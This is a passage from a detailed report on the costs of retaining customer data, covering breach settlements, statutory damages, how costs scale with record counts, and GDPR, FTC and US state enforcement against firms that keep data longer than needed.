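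The type of data explains some of the variation. AT&T paid eight times as much per person for a theft that included Social Security numbers as for one of call and text records. Daily Voice's *AT&T's $177M Data Breach Settlement Approved* (2026) lists expected payments for the first breach of $39 to $40 to claimants whose Social Security number leaked and about $8 to those whose number did not. The gap suggests that both sides attributed most of the harm to the Social Security number, but it doesn't establish that AT&T would have saved $32 a person by deleting the numbers, because the lawyers were dividing a fixed fund.

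Bargaining also explains some of the variation in settlement amounts. Dozens of people objected to AT&T's settlement, and one complaint was that T-Mobile had paid $350 million for a breach of similar size, but no court had determined the damages for either breach.

The settlement cost per person also depends on who is counted. Hunton's *Judge Grants Final Approval of Record Data Breach Settlement* says that the theft from the health insurer Anthem exposed more than 78 million people. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge approves Anthem's $115M data breach settlement* describes 19.1 million plaintiffs, who had to prove that their information was in the database the hackers targeted. The $115 million settlement comes to $6.02 per plaintiff. The larger number is the relevant one for a firm deciding what to delete, because it counts the records exposed.

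### Statutory damages in California

Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, if a firm's failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, each Californian affected can claim between $107 and $799 without proving a loss, or the actual loss if it is greater. The minimum is about 40 times the median settlement per person.

At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the minimum would add $2.14 a year to the expected cost of keeping a Californian's record. The retailer would therefore delete every dormant one, since each is worth $0.25. The maximum would add almost $16, so even active customers' records, which earn $10, would lose money.

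Firms rarely pay these sums in full. Plaintiffs must prove that the firm's security was unreasonable, and a hack alone doesn't establish this. The right to sue covers only some kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, medical information, and email addresses stolen together with passwords, and doesn't extend to an ordinary purchase history. In federal court, *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* also require plaintiffs to show concrete harm, even though California's legislature has set the amount of damages. *TransUnion and Statutory Data Privacy Violations* (2026) recounts that scholars asked after the ruling whether the Supreme Court had severely weakened statutory damages.

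Statutory damages can also add up to more than a judge will accept or a firm can pay. If 12% of the people in AT&T's first breach were Californians, matching the state's share of the US population, the minimum at the time of $100 each would have come to more than $850 million for them alone. The settlement for the whole country was $149 million. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated sales calls, statutory damages of $500 a call produced a $925 million award, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial court to consider whether an award that large was unconstitutional. A plaintiffs' lawyer who demands the full amount risks a long appeal against a bankrupt company.

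California's medical privacy law lets patients claim $1,000 each without proving loss. After a thief stole a computer containing the records of about four million Sutter Health patients, the hospital group faced a claim of about $4 billion. A state appeals court dismissed it in 2014 because nobody had shown that the thief, or anyone else, had looked at the records. If a thief used an AI model to sort stolen records and investigators recovered its logs, those logs might be evidence that the records had been viewed.

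Statutory damages still affect settlement bargaining. T-Mobile's settlement offered a basic payment of $100 to Californians and $25 to everyone else. A firm could reasonably assign a higher c to its Californian records, though still far below $107.

### Which breaches lead to lawsuits

*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) studied the court records of more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. Defendants settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when the court had certified a class.

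The credit monitoring result may not mean that the offer prevents lawsuits, since firms that offer monitoring may also have handled the breach better in other ways. The result is probably also out of date, because free monitoring is now routine and people still sue. The law professor Daniel Solove wrote on TeachPrivacy that most courts dismissed breach cases for lack of harm and yet "the lawsuits keep coming". They may continue because a minority of cases settle for enough to pay for the rest.

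The law firm Duane Morris counted roughly 600 data breach class actions in 2022 and nearly 1,500 in 2024. The earlier study by Romanosky and colleagues found about 20 federal lawsuits a year. The counts are not directly comparable, and one breach can produce many suits. Even so, a theft is much more likely to end in court now than when they collected their data.

### How the cost grows with the number of records

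A settlement divided by the number of people overstates c if doubling the number of records doesn't double the cost.

A common method is to fit the curve cost = k × nᵇ, where n is the number of records and k depends on the firm and the kind of attack. Halving the records halves the cost if b is 1, while the number of records has no effect if b is 0.

In 2016 Sasha Romanosky, then at the research organization RAND, fitted a curve relating the cost of a breach to the number of records and the firm's revenue, using American incidents from the decade to 2014. The collection held 11,705 incidents, but only 265 breaches had enough information for the calculation. *Mathematical Model to Estimate Loss by Cyber Incident in Japan*, by Yamada, Kikuchi and colleagues, reprints the coefficients, which are 0.294 for records and 0.133 for revenue. A breach of ten times as many records therefore cost about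 twice as much. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that the costs generally weren't onerous and were lower than firms' losses from fraud or bad debt.

Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, used data on 2,983 breaches to separate the types of cost. When a breach involved 10% more records, the initial response cost 5% more, later costs such as settlements rose by 2.5%, and fines and court judgments rose by 2%. The number of records had little effect on whether a firm faced the later costs, so deleting data somewhat reduces the cost of a lawsuit but does little to prevent one.

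| Study | Data | Cost measured | Saving from halving the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs | Company interviews by the Ponemon Institute | Total | 41% |
| Romanosky | 265 US breaches | Total | 18% |
| Theriot and Gowan | Subsets of 2,983 breaches | Initial response | 30% |
| Theriot and Gowan | Subsets of 2,983 breaches | Settlements and other later costs | 16% |
| Theriot and Gowan | Subsets of 2,983 breaches | Fines and judgments | 13% |
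| Yamada and colleagues | 144 Japanese records | Exceptional losses in company accounts | 3% (not statistically significant) |

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, is also the source of the best-known averages. It divides total losses by total records, which came to $161 a record for the year to March 2021, according to ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach*. Multiplying such an average by the number of records in a large database gives implausibly high totals. Theriot and Gowan point out that an earlier Ponemon average of $150 implies a loss of $1.5 billion for ten million records, whereas a curve by the data analyst Jay Jacobs gives $448 million, which still looks high next to the costs of actual breaches.

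The Japanese result is weak evidence that the number of records doesn't matter. Yamada and colleagues estimated the loss from each breach using the exceptional losses in the company's annual accounts, which also include losses from closed factories and abandoned projects. Larger companies have more of these other losses, so it is unsurprising that revenue predicted the estimates well and the number of victims did not.

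All of these studies compare different firms, and revenue and industry only partly account for the differences between a company with 50 million customers and one with 50,000. Nobody has observed the same breach with and without the old records. Theriot and Gowan also left out breaches with no recorded loss when they estimated each type of cost.

Despite these weaknesses, the curves help check the retailer's $4 figure. Theriot and Gowan put Anthem's costs at $281 million for the initial response, $115 million for the class action and $16 million for a fine, on 82 million records. That averages $5.02 a record, but applying their growth rates to each part shows that holding one record fewer saves only about $2.16. At that c, the retailer's dormant records are worth deleting only when p reaches 11.6%, far above the 2.4% to 4.4% that the attack data suggest. The old records, valued at $0.03 each,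 are still worth deleting.

The contents of exposed records can matter far more than their number. In 2017 the insurer Aetna sent about 12,000 people letters whose envelope windows could reveal that they took HIV medication. Theriot and Gowan report settlement costs of $19 million, nearly $1,600 a person. If a theft could expose a similar fact about the retailer's customers, deleting that one field would reduce potential settlement costs more than deleting millions of old addresses.

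### Whether old data counts against a firm

Former customers make up most of the victims in some of the largest breaches. AT&T said in March 2024 that the first of its two leaks involved 7.6 million current account holders and 65.4 million former ones. T-Mobile's first count in 2021 included 7.8 million current customers on monthly contracts and just over 40 million former or prospective customers who had applied for credit. Capital One lost credit card applications going back to 2005, and some of the applicants may never have become customers.

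AT&T's figures allow a rough estimate of how much former customers' records added to its settlement. If settlements grow with the number of records as Theriot and Gowan found, a leak limited to current customers would have cost about $83 million instead of $149 million, a saving of about $1 for each former customer. If the lawyers instead bargained over a fixed sum per person, the saving would have been about $133 million, or $2.04 each. With a 2.4% to 4.4% chance of theft each year, the settlement adds between 2 and 9 cents a year to the expected cost of keeping a former customer's record.

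Old records can also make a negligence claim easier to bring. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that a hospital group owed a duty of care to 62,000 current and former employees because it had collected their data and stored it on internet-connected computers. The duty followed from storing the data, so it did not end when an employee left.

In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit came closer to treating retention as evidence against the firm. Carlos Ramirez had stopped working for the airport retailer in 2014, and a ransomware gang took his Social Security number in 2020. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Eleventh Circuit revived the negligence claim, reasoning that a large company with an extensive database of former employees could have foreseen an attack. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it did not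 rule that keeping the data was careless. The plaintiffs in *Clemens* and *Bohnak* were also former employees, and neither court suggested that this gave them less right to sue.

Complaints now routinely allege that a company kept data longer than it needed to. Judges seldom rule on the allegation because the cases settle, usually with a denial of wrongdoing. The allegation makes causation simple to argue, since a thief could not have taken a record that the company had deleted. A plaintiff who blames weak passwords, by contrast, has to show that stronger ones would have stopped the intruder.

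Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act ties liability directly to data retention. It bars merchants from keeping card security codes, PINs and the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after the bank authorizes a payment, or for more than 48 hours after authorization of a PIN debit transaction. A merchant that breaks the rule and suffers a breach must reimburse banks for costs such as replacing cards. In 2014 a federal judge let banks sue Target under this law over the theft of 40 million card numbers. Theriot and Gowan estimate that replacing a card costs about $10, so a merchant that is breached while keeping the forbidden data faces a cost per card well above the few dollars of an ordinary settlement.

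A settlement can also require a company to delete data. The health insurer Excellus faced 14 lawsuits over a breach that began in 2013 and affected about 9.3 million policyholders, according to Orrick's *District Court approves final class action privacy settlement* (2022). In the settlement, Excellus agreed to dispose of records containing personal or health information within a year after their retention period ends.

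### Laws that shield firms with a security program

Several states limit lawsuits against firms that follow a recognized security standard. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018, giving a firm a defense to negligence and similar claims if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST or the payment card industry's rules. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Connecticut's law protects a firm only from punitive damages, and Texas offers the same protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee went further in 2024 by barring class actions over a breach, even against firms with no security program, unless the firm was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

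These laws reward firms only indirectly for holding less data. Ohio's law adjusts the required program to a business's size and resources and the sensitivity of its information, but sets no limit on how long a firm may keep a record. Some of the listed frameworks cover disposal. The payment card rules require merchants to keep stored card data to a minimum. NIST's framework has included destroying data according to a policy, though a firm whose policy is to keep customer records for thirty years could satisfy that provision.

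The shield may encourage a firm to keep more data. Suppose class actions account for $1.50 of the retailer's $4, and the shield fully protects the retailer from them. Its c falls to $2.50, and p must reach 10% instead of 6.25% before it deletes the dormant records. The model by Fainmesser and colleagues predicts the same problem for minimum security requirements. A legislature could avoid it by limiting the shield to records that the firm still had a documented reason to hold.

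The reasonable safeguards listed in New York's SHIELD Act include disposing of private information within a reasonable time after the business no longer needs it. Consumers can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

### Damages in Europe

European victims must prove damage, though they don't need to meet an American standing test. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, May 2023), a man was upset to learn that Austria's postal service had linked him to a far-right party while using statistics to guess people's political leanings. The EU's Court of Justice held that Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation only if the infringement caused them damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

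The EU Court of Justice applied this reasoning to a breach in December 2023 (C-340/21), after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency and published records on more than six million people. It held that fear of future misuse can be damage if a national court finds the fear well founded. It also held that a successful hack does not prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency has to prove it was adequate. In the United States, plaintiffs normally have to prove that security was inadequate.

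Good security should be a weaker defense when a firm has kept a record for too long. Keeping a record past the permitted period breaches Article 5 however secure the firm's network is, and the thief could not have taken the record if the firm had deleted it on time. The victim would still have to prove damage.

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control over one's data is itself damage, even without misuse or particular distress, and suggested about €100 as suitable compensation. The case involved Facebook. Between 2018 and 2019, outsiders had entered huge numbers of possible phone numbers into its search function to link them to profiles, and in 2021 someone published the data of about 533 million users. The court also said that Facebook's default setting, which let everyone find a user by phone number, probably violated the principle of data minimization.

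About six million of those users were in Germany, so €100 each would come to €600 million. But most people don't sue over €100, and a German court doesn't automatically include them in a case as an American class action would. If 2% of the German users claimed, the average cost would be €2 a record, close to what AT&T paid. If claims companies or consumer groups could sign up a tenth of them, the German rule would cost firms much more than American settlements do.

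In Britain, the Supreme Court rejected an American-style mass claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The court held that, under the data protection law in force at the time, loss of control alone did not entitle users to compensation. Each person would have to prove damage or distress, so Lloyd could not claim compensation for all of them.

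In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal made it easier for individuals to bring claims. A pension administrator had posted the annual statements of more than 750 Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses it still had on file. No hacker was involved. A judge struck out nearly all the claims because most officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelope. The Court of Appeal revived them, holding that officers need not prove that a stranger read the letter or that the harm met a threshold of seriousness. A fear of misuse must still be well founded, so an officer whose envelope came back unopened may recover nothing.

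## Regulators' decisions on data kept without need

A lawsuit over stolen data requires a theft and usually a victim who can show harm, but a regulator can act without either. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a firm breaks the law as soon as it keeps personal data longer than its purposes require, so a regulator can fine the firm and order it to delete the data before anyone steals it. In other cases, regulators investigate a theft and find records that the firm should have deleted years earlier.

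A regulator can fine a firm for keeping excess data even if none is stolen, so the keep-or-delete rule must include that cost. If q is the yearly chance of such a fine, and f is the fine divided by the number of excess records, each excess record costs q × f a year on top of p × c, the expected cost of theft. Better security lowers p but not q. A fine that follows a theft is already included in c.

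### Fines without a theft

Deutsche Wohnen, one of Germany's largest landlords, stored tenants' files in an electronic archive that had no way of deleting anything, so former tenants' papers stayed there indefinitely. The files included salary statements, bank statements, extracts from employment contracts, and tax and health insurance data, according to a statement from Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026). An impostor could do far more with such a file than with a purchase history.

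The authority first told the company that the archive broke the rules. When that had no effect, it fined the company €14.5 million in October 2019. It also imposed a fine of between €6,000 and €17,000 in each of 15 cases involving individual tenants, according to Conformally.

The main fine has been in the courts ever since. A Berlin court overturned it in 2021 because German law required the authority to blame a specific person or executive, Compliance Week reported. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (C-807/21) that authorities can fine a company directly, without blaming a specific person, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if it never thought about the law. A company that the regulator had already warned would find it hard to argue that it was unaware.

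On June 9, 2026, the Berlin court found that Deutsche Wohnen had violated the minimization and storage limitation principles. It held that deleting former tenants' sensitive data on time was technically possible and reasonable for the company. But it cut the fine to €900,000, a figure the authority left out of its announcement.

*Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026), by the company's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, explains the reduction. Deutsche Wohnen had spent more than €4 million converting the archive by the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, it had already stopped copying identity and credit documents, and no outsider had gained access to the files. The court still thought the company could have finished the project, which began in 2016, sooner. Either side could appeal when the court gave its judgment, according to MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's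 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026).

The fine is now less than a quarter of what the company had spent on fixing the problem. If the court reduced the fine because of that spending, a landlord would be wrong to conclude from these two amounts that it should do nothing and pay, since without the spending the fine might have stayed closer to the original €14.5 million.

Denmark has brought several cases of this kind. Its regulator normally can't impose GDPR fines, so it reports the company to the police and recommends a sum, and a court decides. In March 2019 it reported its first company, the Copenhagen taxi firm Taxa 4x35. The firm deleted passengers' names after two years but kept their phone numbers for five, so it could still trace 8,873,333 trips to someone, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Taxa 4x35*. A record of where a phone's owner has been at night could embarrass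 or endanger them if someone malicious obtained it.

Horten's *Recommended GDPR fine of DKK 1.2 mill to Danish taxi company* explains that Taxa kept the phone numbers because it wanted the trip data for developing its business and because its software used the numbers as the key linking records. The regulator replied that an awkward computer system does not justify keeping data for three extra years. According to IAPP, the company conceded that an account number would have served the same purpose.

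The regulator recommended a fine of 1.2 million kroner, about 2% of the company's yearly turnover. In January 2023 a court agreed that Taxa had broken the law but thought 300,000 kroner was enough, then reduced that to 100,000 kroner (about €13,400, or 0.15 euro cents per trip) because the case had taken so long. Prosecutors appealed for a higher fine.

The closest real example of the retailer's situation in the worked example is the furniture chain ILVA, formerly IDdesign. In 2018 inspectors found that an old computer system there held the names, addresses, phone numbers, emails and purchase histories of about 350,000 customers. Three independent shops still used the system after the rest of the chain had moved to newer software, and nobody had set a date for deleting any of the data.

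A Danish court fined ILVA 100,000 kroner in 2021. Njord Law's *IDdesign A/S idømt bøde på 100.000 kr. for overtrædelse af databeskyttelsesforordningen* lists the reasons for the low fine: it was a first offense, the data were ordinary, staff rarely opened the system, and no customer had suffered harm. The court accepted that the company had forgotten these records while it concentrated on the rest of its 57 data systems. Under the keep-or-delete rule, ILVA should have deleted the records because they earned it next to nothing, but nobody there had made the comparison the rule requires.

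Prosecutors appealed, and the Danish High Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whose turnover counts when a subsidiary breaks the law. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group. The High Court raised the fine to 1.5 million kroner in September 2025, according to Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025). That is fifteen times the first fine but only about €0.57 per customer.

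A third Danish case involved the hotel chain Arp-Hansen, which had kept about 500,000 customer profiles past its own deletion dates. A district court imposed no fine, but the High Court fined the company one million kroner in 2023, as noted in IAPP's *Denmark's High Court fines hotel chain over data storage* (2023).

Collecting more personal data than necessary can also lead to a fine. In 2025 Poland's regulator fined ING Bank Śląski about €4.3 million for scanning customers' identity documents without checking whether it needed to. Copies of identity cards are among the most useful things a thief can find, and thieves can't steal them from a bank that looks at the cards without copying them.

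### Fines after a theft

In October 2024 an attacker broke into the systems of two French sister companies, the mobile operator Free Mobile and the home internet provider Free, and reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts. The data included bank account numbers for people who were customers of both companies. More than 2,500 people complained. France's data protection authority, CNIL, inspected the companies and in January 2026 fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million (CNIL, *Data breach*, 2026).

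The authority found weak security and an incomplete notice to customers at both companies. It found that Free Mobile had also violated the storage limitation rule, because the company had no process for sorting former subscribers' data and deleting what it no longer needed. Free Mobile still held data from more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, including three million that had ended over ten years earlier, according to Particle.news' *CNIL Fines Free Mobile €27 Million and Free €15 Million*.

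CNIL did not divide Free Mobile's €27 million fine between the offenses, so the part for retention could be anything from almost nothing to about €12 million. The upper figure is the difference between Free Mobile's fine and Free's €15 million fine, and equals €0.80 for each of the 15 million old contracts. The lower figure is possible because Free Mobile has about twice as many subscribers as Free, and twice Free's fine would be €30 million, more than Free Mobile paid.

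It is also unclear how many of the old contracts the attacker took. heise's *Million-euro fine after data breach* says Free Mobile's failure to sort its records needlessly increased the amount of data stolen. CNIL's finding, however, concerns what the company held on the day of the inspection. The two companies had roughly 23 million subscribers at the time of the attack, so most of the 24 million stolen contracts could have been current.

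CNIL gave Free Mobile six months to finish deleting the old data. The company may keep only the records that accounting law requires, for ten years. An order like this can matter more than the fine to a firm that values its archive, because it must give up the records however profitable they are. Free objected to the severity of the decision, which a company can challenge before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

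In a smaller French case, the stolen data should already have been deleted. The music service Deezer had hired Mobius Solutions, which makes marketing tools. Mobius kept its copy of data on more than 46 million Deezer users after the contract ended, and some of it later appeared for sale online. CNIL fined Mobius €1 million in December 2025, or about two cents per user. Deezer's own deletion schedule could not have protected these users, because a former supplier held the copy.

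British regulators have said less about retention in their decisions. Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes, lost the data of 6,656,037 people in an attack in March 2023, and the Information Commissioner's Office fined it £14 million in October 2025. Clifford Chance (2025) lists only security offenses, such as failing to stop the intruder from moving through the network and responding too slowly to alerts. Pension administrators must keep records for decades, so Capita may have had little to delete.

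In 2020 the UK's ICO fined the airline Cathay Pacific £500,000 after a data theft affecting 9.4 million people, and it listed overlong retention among the airline's security failings. Under that approach, a regulator can treat keeping unneeded data as poor security and doesn't need a separate storage rule.

### How large the fines are

The actual fines are far below the GDPR's maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover. In the table, the percentages for ILVA and the taxi and hotel firms are based on each company's own revenue, while the percentage for Free Mobile and Free is based on that of their parent group, Iliad.

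| Company | Records | Fine | Share of yearly revenue | Fine per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No theft** | | | | |
| Deutsche Wohnen | Unpublished | €900,000 | 0.06% | Unknown |
| Taxa 4x35 | 8.9 million trips | €13,400 | 0.18% | €0.0015 |
| Arp-Hansen | 500,000 profiles | €134,000 | 0.08% | €0.27 |
| ILVA | 350,000 customers | €200,900 | 0.09% | €0.57 |
| **After a theft** | | | | |
| Free Mobile and Free | 24 million contracts | €42 million | 0.4% | €1.75 |
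| Capita | 6.7 million people | £14 million | 0.6% | £2.10 |

Fines after a data theft are similar per person to the median American settlement of about $2.50. These per-person amounts overstate what a firm would save by deleting a record, because most of the money was for weak security. If fines grow with the number of records as slowly as Theriot and Gowan found, keeping one more old contract would have added about €0.35 to the fines on Free Mobile and Free.

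ILVA's fine, roughly $0.65 a customer, is the best guide to f for the retailer. A dormant record is worth $0.25 a year and costs the retailer $0.08 in expected theft losses. For deletion to save money, the risk of a fine would have to add $0.17 to that cost, which requires a 26% chance of a fine each year. If p has risen to 4.4%, as the high end of the attack data suggests, an 11% chance would be enough.

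### How common they are

The real chance is far below 11% for a typical firm. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), by the law firm CMS, counts 2,685 GDPR fines in its public database from 2018 to March 1, 2026, totaling €6.11 billion. The database grew by 440 fines in a year. Over roughly the same period, European authorities received an average of 443 data breach reports a day, according to Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*. Even if every fine had followed a breach report, fewer than one report in 300 would have led to a published fine.

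CMS sorts fines into nine categories, none specific to minimization or retention. Most such cases fall under "non-compliance with general data processing principles", which also covers many other violations. The articles that regulators cite are a better guide to how common these cases are. In Captain Compliance's *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker*, a copy of the CMS database from autumn 2025, 15 of the first 117 entries (13%) cite the minimization or storage limitation rule. Those entries are not a random sample, since they include a long run of small Czech fines, many for mishandling people's requests to see their data.

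France publishes a fuller list that gives the main offenses in every case. CNIL (2026) lists 83 sanctions for 2025, of which 28, or about a third, mention minimization or retention. If the share of fines that do so across Europe is between 13% and a third, regulators have issued between 350 and 900 such fines since 2018, or about 60 to 150 a year at the current pace.

Few of these cases resemble the retailer's. Of the 28 French sanctions, 16 involved surveillance cameras, typically in shops or workplaces. The 28 fines had a median of about €18,500 and totaled about €2.4 million, or 0.5% of the €486.8 million total in CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Two fines over advertising cookies made up nearly all the rest of that total. The largest of the 28 were €1 million for the marketing toolmaker and €600,000 for an online furniture seller, whose other offenses included sending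 marketing messages without consent. The fine on Free Mobile a few days into 2026 was eleven times the total for all 28, although it also covered security failures.

The database has large gaps. Countries differ in which decisions they publish, and CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) says that the true number of cases is probably much higher. Spain alone accounts for 1,048 of the 2,685 fines. The Danish entries show how errors creep in:

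- Taxa 4x35 still appears with the €160,000 that the regulator recommended, not the €13,400 that the court imposed.
- The ILVA case appears twice, once with the final fine and once as GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *IDdesign A / S*, with the fine that the High Court replaced.
- In Captain Compliance's copy, the later ILVA entry has no article number, so anyone searching for storage limitation cases by article would miss it.

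Totals differ between law firms as well. DLA Piper puts all GDPR fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, about a billion more than CMS.

A typical firm's q is therefore small, but it varies between firms. Complaints start many investigations, and a company with millions of customers attracts more complaints. A theft raises the chance much further, because inspectors examining security can also ask about the age of the data. If AI-assisted intrusion makes thefts more common, more firms will face such inspections. For most of them, the risk of a retention fine therefore depends largely on p.

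### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would narrow the definition of personal data but leave the wording of both rules unchanged. A company that could not reasonably identify the people behind a set of coded records would no longer have to apply the rules to those records, even if another company could identify the people. The member states want to keep the existing definition, and the present rules apply until they and the European Parliament agree on a text.

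Other parts of the package could affect enforcement. Firms must now report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The Commission proposed requiring a report only if the risk is high, and allowing 96 hours. Regulators would then hear about fewer thefts and have fewer chances to find old data. The Commission also proposed confirming that developing AI can be a legitimate interest for using personal data if developers apply safeguards, including minimization when they choose and use training data. That would make it easier to justify a new use for old records, and so raise v.

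### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

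Needless retention fits this definition well. People seldom know that a company still has their data, so they can't protect themselves. The last condition works much like Learned Hand's formula for negligence, since it compares the expected harm to the people in the records with the benefits of keeping the records. But only benefits to consumers or competition count, so a company has little to weigh against the harm if a record earns it money but does nothing for customers.

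The FTC has argued since at least 2005 that keeping unneeded data is a security failure. That year, it alleged that several security failures by the retail chain BJ's Wholesale Club, taken together, were an unfair practice. One was storing customers' card details for up to 30 days when it no longer had a business need for them.

Later orders have required companies to delete data. In 2020, an intruder stole the data of about 2.5 million people from Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, after getting into an employee's account on a code-hosting site. In January 2023, the FTC ordered Drizly to destroy any personal data it did not need to serve customers and to report what it had destroyed. The order also applies personally to the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, who must set up a security program at any company he later runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people.

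Blackbaud sells software that charities, schools and hospitals use to keep track of donors and patients. In February 2020 an attacker logged in with a customer's password and stayed for three months, copying the backup files of more than 13,000 customers. Blackbaud paid a ransom of 24 bitcoin for a promise to delete the data, but could not verify that the attacker did so. The FTC found that the company had kept data belonging to former customers, and even to organizations that had never become customers, for years longer than it needed. It charged this as an unfair practice, separately from the weak security. The final order, in May 2024, requires Blackbaud to delete the data it no longer needs.

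The two orders also require a written retention schedule. For each type of personal data, the company must state why it holds the data, what business need justifies keeping them, and when it will delete them. It cannot plan to keep data indefinitely, but it otherwise chooses the periods itself, so a long period with a plausible reason might satisfy the FTC. Such orders normally last 20 years.

Blackbaud paid the FTC nothing. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though violating an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. States can seek money for a first violation. Blackbaud paid $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia in 2023 and $6.75 million to California in 2024. It also paid $3 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, over misleading statements to investors. The total of about $59 million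 is roughly 5% of its yearly revenue, a far larger share than in any of the European cases. None of these settlements set a separate amount for retention.

The FTC can also act when no data has been stolen. In January 2024 it accused the advertising company InMarket of unfairly keeping people's location histories for five years. If a more specific law applies, the agency can seek a penalty at once. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in 2023 after the FTC accused it of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely, in violation of a law on children's privacy. The penalty was less than 0.01% of Amazon's yearly sales of more than $500 billion.

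The FTC has continued to propose these orders since the change of administration. In December 2025 it proposed similar deletion terms for Illuminate Education, a school software company from which an intruder took the data of more than ten million students.

### New York, Maryland and California

New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies it regulates to regularly dispose of nonpublic information they no longer need for business. This rule, section 500.13 of its cybersecurity regulation, lets them keep information if another law requires it or if "targeted disposal is not reasonably feasible" because of how they store it. Denmark's regulator rejected much the same excuse from Taxa 4x35.

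The department has enforced the rule mainly after thefts of data from email accounts. EyeMed, which administers vision insurance, paid $4.5 million in 2022 after an intruder entered a mailbox that nine employees shared and that held six years of customers' data. The breach affected about 2.1 million people nationwide, so the penalty was about $2 per person. Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, paid $2 million in 2025 after a phishing attack on an employee whose account held over a decade of email. The company had no deletion policy for email. The attack exposed the data of about 90,000 people, so the penalty was about $22 per person.

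In both cases the department also found other failings, such as missing multi-factor authentication, so it is again unknown how much of each penalty was for keeping old email. But automatic deletion after two or three years would have removed much of what the intruders could read, and it is one of the cheapest measures available to a firm.

Maryland has gone further than most states in limiting what firms collect. Many state privacy laws let a company collect whatever it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can collect more by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, allows only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Collecting data to improve advertising or to train a model for some other use is hard to justify under that standard.

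The general limit covers collection, so it does little about records that a firm already holds. A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as health information and precise location. A firm may not collect, process (which includes storing) or share such data unless this is strictly necessary for the service that the consumer requested. A pharmacy website would have trouble justifying keeping the health details of someone who left five years ago, unless another law requires it.

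Enforcement has barely had time to begin because the law applies to data processing only from April 2026. Until April 2027, the state's attorney general may give a company 60 days to fix a violation instead of penalizing it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeat offenses. Consumers can't sue under the law.

California's privacy law requires a business's collection, use and retention of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and the state's privacy regulator has started to enforce that requirement. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500, partly because it demanded more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. The case concerned a web form and improved Honda's security only slightly.

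### Whether "necessary" is too vague to enforce

Companies complain that nobody can tell them what "necessary" means. After eight years of the GDPR, Latham & Watkins says courts still have not settled when a company must delete personal data. The firm points to a real conflict in the Deutsche Wohnen case, where the privacy regulator wanted documents deleted that tax authorities and auditors wanted preserved unaltered. CMS calls Article 5 a "catch-all provision" that may be difficult to grasp. Computer scientists have also found the word hard to define, as the recommendation tests by Leysen and colleagues showed.

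In 2018 a US federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required the company to make its security reasonable without specifying what it had to do or stop doing. A retention schedule with fixed dates avoids that problem because a judge can check whether the company met those dates.

European regulators' decisions suggest that the companies they fine have not reached the hard questions of interpretation. Deutsche Wohnen's archive could not delete anything, ILVA had set no deadline for deletion, and Free Mobile had not sorted its former subscribers' data. None of them could defend its retention period because none had chosen one. Accounting law required Free Mobile to keep invoices, so CNIL said it should separate them from everything else, which is tedious but does not depend on what a word means.

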